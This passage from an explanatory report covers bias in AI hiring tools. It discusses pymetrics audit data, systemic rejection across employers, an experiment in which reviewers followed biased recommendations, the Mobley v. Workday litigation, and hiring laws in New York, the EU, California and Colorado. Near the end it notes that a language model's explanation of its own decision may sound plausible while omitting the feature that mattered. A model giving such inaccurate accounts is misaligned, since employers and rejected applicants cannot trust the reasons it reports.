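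Missing data is a bigger worry. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, and the study excluded positions where too few people had stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm. That seems likely for the totals, but people who state their race may differ from those who don't, which could make the percentages too high or too low.

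The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove such differences from every model before using it. A model can pass that check on one set of people and still produce a gap among actual applicants. The study has no performance data, so it can't establish whether the games predict good work. An employer would need to show that they do to defend using them.

The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes further than the paper in two places. It describes 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. It also states that the tools increase racial bias, but the study has no data on whom these employers would have chosen without pymetrics.

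### Ten chances or one

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their screens are independent, someone who applies to all ten has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of being rejected by every employer. If all ten use copies of the same screen, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so that chance rises to one half. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so none of them would notice a difference.

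Even screens that differ can reject many of the same applicants. Suppose the games split applicants into two equal groups, and each of ten different models rejects 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Each model rejects half of all applicants, but 1.4% of applicants fail all ten (0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰), about 14 times as many as with independent screens.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The paper uses a more careful baseline, calculating from each position's own rejection rate how often all the applicants would be rejected if a different one were chosen at random for each position.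 Systemic rejection exceeded this baseline for every number of applications.

Identical models caused little of it. Pymetrics used 42 models at more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. A more likely cause is that different models weigh the same games in similar ways. Pymetrics also reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly while ill may carry those results into every application they make in that time.

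Some agreement between screens is desirable. If ten employers all need careful bookkeepers, ten good tests will reject the same careless applicants. The study didn't measure ability, so it can't separate this justified agreement from shared mistakes.

The researchers' comparison with other hiring does not settle this. They reanalysed the applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 large US companies and found about as many systemic rejections as independent decisions would produce, so they infer that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers few differences in ability to agree on. Real applicants vary far more, and employers who shared no software would probably also agree about many of them. The reanalysis also had to treat résumés with the same name and a few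 other matching traits as one person, although their addresses differed.

To find out whether rejected people had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, which worked for 939 applicants. Even the least successful of them passed 52 models. In a more realistic version of the test, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. They then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. An applicant who passes a model only moves on to a recruiter, who may still reject them.

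An employer that audits its own software can't detect systemic rejection, because it doesn't know whether other employers also rejected the applicant. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) proposes that the EEOC collect information on which candidates are rejected across employers and how much of this is due to algorithms. Language models would be an obvious subject for such an inquiry, since tools from rival vendors may run on the same few models. In the simulated hiring by Bone and colleagues, at least nine of ten models disfavoured the same fifth of older candidates.

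### Do reviewers correct the software?

Vendors often answer such concerns by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the software for good reasons. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable rounds of résumé screening.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with work histories that earlier volunteers had rated about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

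Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had set the bias themselves. For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three embedding models, which Wilson and Caliskan had audited earlier, favoured White men in simulations. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

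| Recommendations | Recommendations that favoured White candidates | Chance that people chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever direction the bias ran. They resisted a little only when the recommendations were completely one-sided. Results were similar for low-paid jobs.

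The recommendations also influenced participants who called them poor. When the software recommended no White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than without recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening candidates seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant.

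The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters defer. Because the four candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the recommendation, and using it to break a tie was sensible. The participants were also online volunteers with nothing at stake. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because someone chose the unqualified candidate. A recruiter who sees a much better candidate at the bottom of the list may well overrule the software. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

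Even so, the reviewers provided almost no protection in close calls, where a model's small preferences matter most. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bursell and Roumbanis at a large company, in which people who worked from algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people judging alone. Members of the Washington team argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules that only require a human in the loop are not enough. A better safeguard might be to have recruiters record their own choice before seeing the model's, at least for a sample of applications, so the employer can compare the two.

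### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit about hiring software concerns Workday, a business-software company that says it has more than 11,500 customers, though not all of them buy its recruiting product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and being rejected every time. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that no person had read his applications.

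A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, about 13 applications per offer. An applicant with a 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, even if the decisions were independent and fair.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the tools learn whom to favour from employers' existing workforces, much as pymetrics's models do by design. Workday denies this. Mobley's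 résumé also lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have disclosed his race. If it did, this could have helped or hurt him, since some language models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments favoured applicants linked to Morehouse.

Workday did not employ Mobley or consider doing so. He argues that it is liable as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join.

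Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe the ruling of 22 June 2026. Lin made four decisions:

- Claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed, even for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.
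- One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, can pursue a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.
- Another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, can't add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the court had not given permission for it.
- The plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is also liable as an employer that uses the tools to hire its own staff, for the same reason.

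A penalty for career gaps can disadvantage people who stopped working for cancer treatment, even though it looks neutral. If Hughes wins the disability claim, employers will have a strong reason to check how their software treats gaps. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability on behalf of classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that each customer decides whether to turn the features on and whom to reject. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the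 same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last point supports Workday's argument that a rejection doesn't prove the software was responsible. But it can't show that the features have no effect, because the people who made the declarations aren't a random sample of applicants. A proper test would compare the selection rates of different groups at the same employer with a feature on and off. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

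The case also shows how hard it is to detect bias through a lawsuit. Workday tests its tools for bias, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs can't have the testing data, because Workday's lawyers selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that the court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no right to demand them from the customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. The plaintiffs will receive the workforce reports that Workday files with the government about its own staff. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse the age claim because the data they did obtain contains no ages.

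Even good data could lead to the wrong conclusion if the court pools it. Lin allowed the age collective, reasoning that plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the net effect of a unified policy even if some units show no effect, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. This makes a large case possible. But at pymetrics, the pooled results passed the four-fifths test even though a tenth of positions failed it for Black applicants.

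### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which imposes duties on employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion, whether or not anyone sues. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out these duties. An independent auditor must check the tool every year and calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

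The audits don't have to cover age or disability, so they can miss the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found in all ten of their models. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance also appears to let vendors merge data from different employers and positions, the step that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score among other things and conclude that the law doesn't apply. But participants in the Washington experiment were also free to weigh everything themselves, and they mostly followed the recommendations. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that the law did little for ordinary job seekers and warned about the discretion such laws give employers. When a company has published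 no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or decided the law didn't cover it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

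Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, closer reviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller found. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but because it waits for complaints, it would find little evidence either way.

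### Europe, California and Colorado

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, and classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues think this probably includes pymetrics's models. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, and the act mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it and the main reasons for it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

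California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules that took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. In a dispute, whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results can count for or against it. The plaintiffs have obtained little data from Workday, so the records could matter as much as the testing.

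Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Both the dates and the duties in such laws can change, so employers should check the versions in force.

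### Which rules would reveal a preference for prestige

In the previous section's example, a bonus for famous former employers meant that 22.5% of White applicants advanced but only 18% of Black applicants, fewer of whom had worked for such firms. The adverse impact ratio is 18 ÷ 22.5, or 0.8. This is not below four-fifths, so the published results of a New York audit would not indicate a problem. If equal shares of both groups had worked for famous firms, the ratio would be 1, even with the same bonus.

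A preference for applicants from prestigious firms can support a disparate-impact claim if it harms a protected group enough. The employer would then have to show that the preference serves the job, which is roughly the right test. But a White applicant from an unknown firm who loses out to a White applicant from a famous one has no such claim, and neither California's rules nor the bias provisions in Colorado and the EU would help.

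Laws that require employers to explain their hiring tools or decisions come closer to addressing a preference for well-known employers. New York's notice must name the characteristics that a tool assesses, though an employer might satisfy this by writing "work history" without saying that some employers' names count for more. Colorado's statement of reasons and the EU's explanation apply to individual decisions, so an applicant could in principle learn from them that a lesser-known employer counted against them. This depends on the employer knowing the real reason. If the employer passes on a language model's account of its own decision, the explanation may sound plausible but omit the feature that mattered.

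None of these laws requires a paired-résumé audit that varies former employers or schools, although an employer that already tests names could add one with little extra work by reusing the same postings and prompt.
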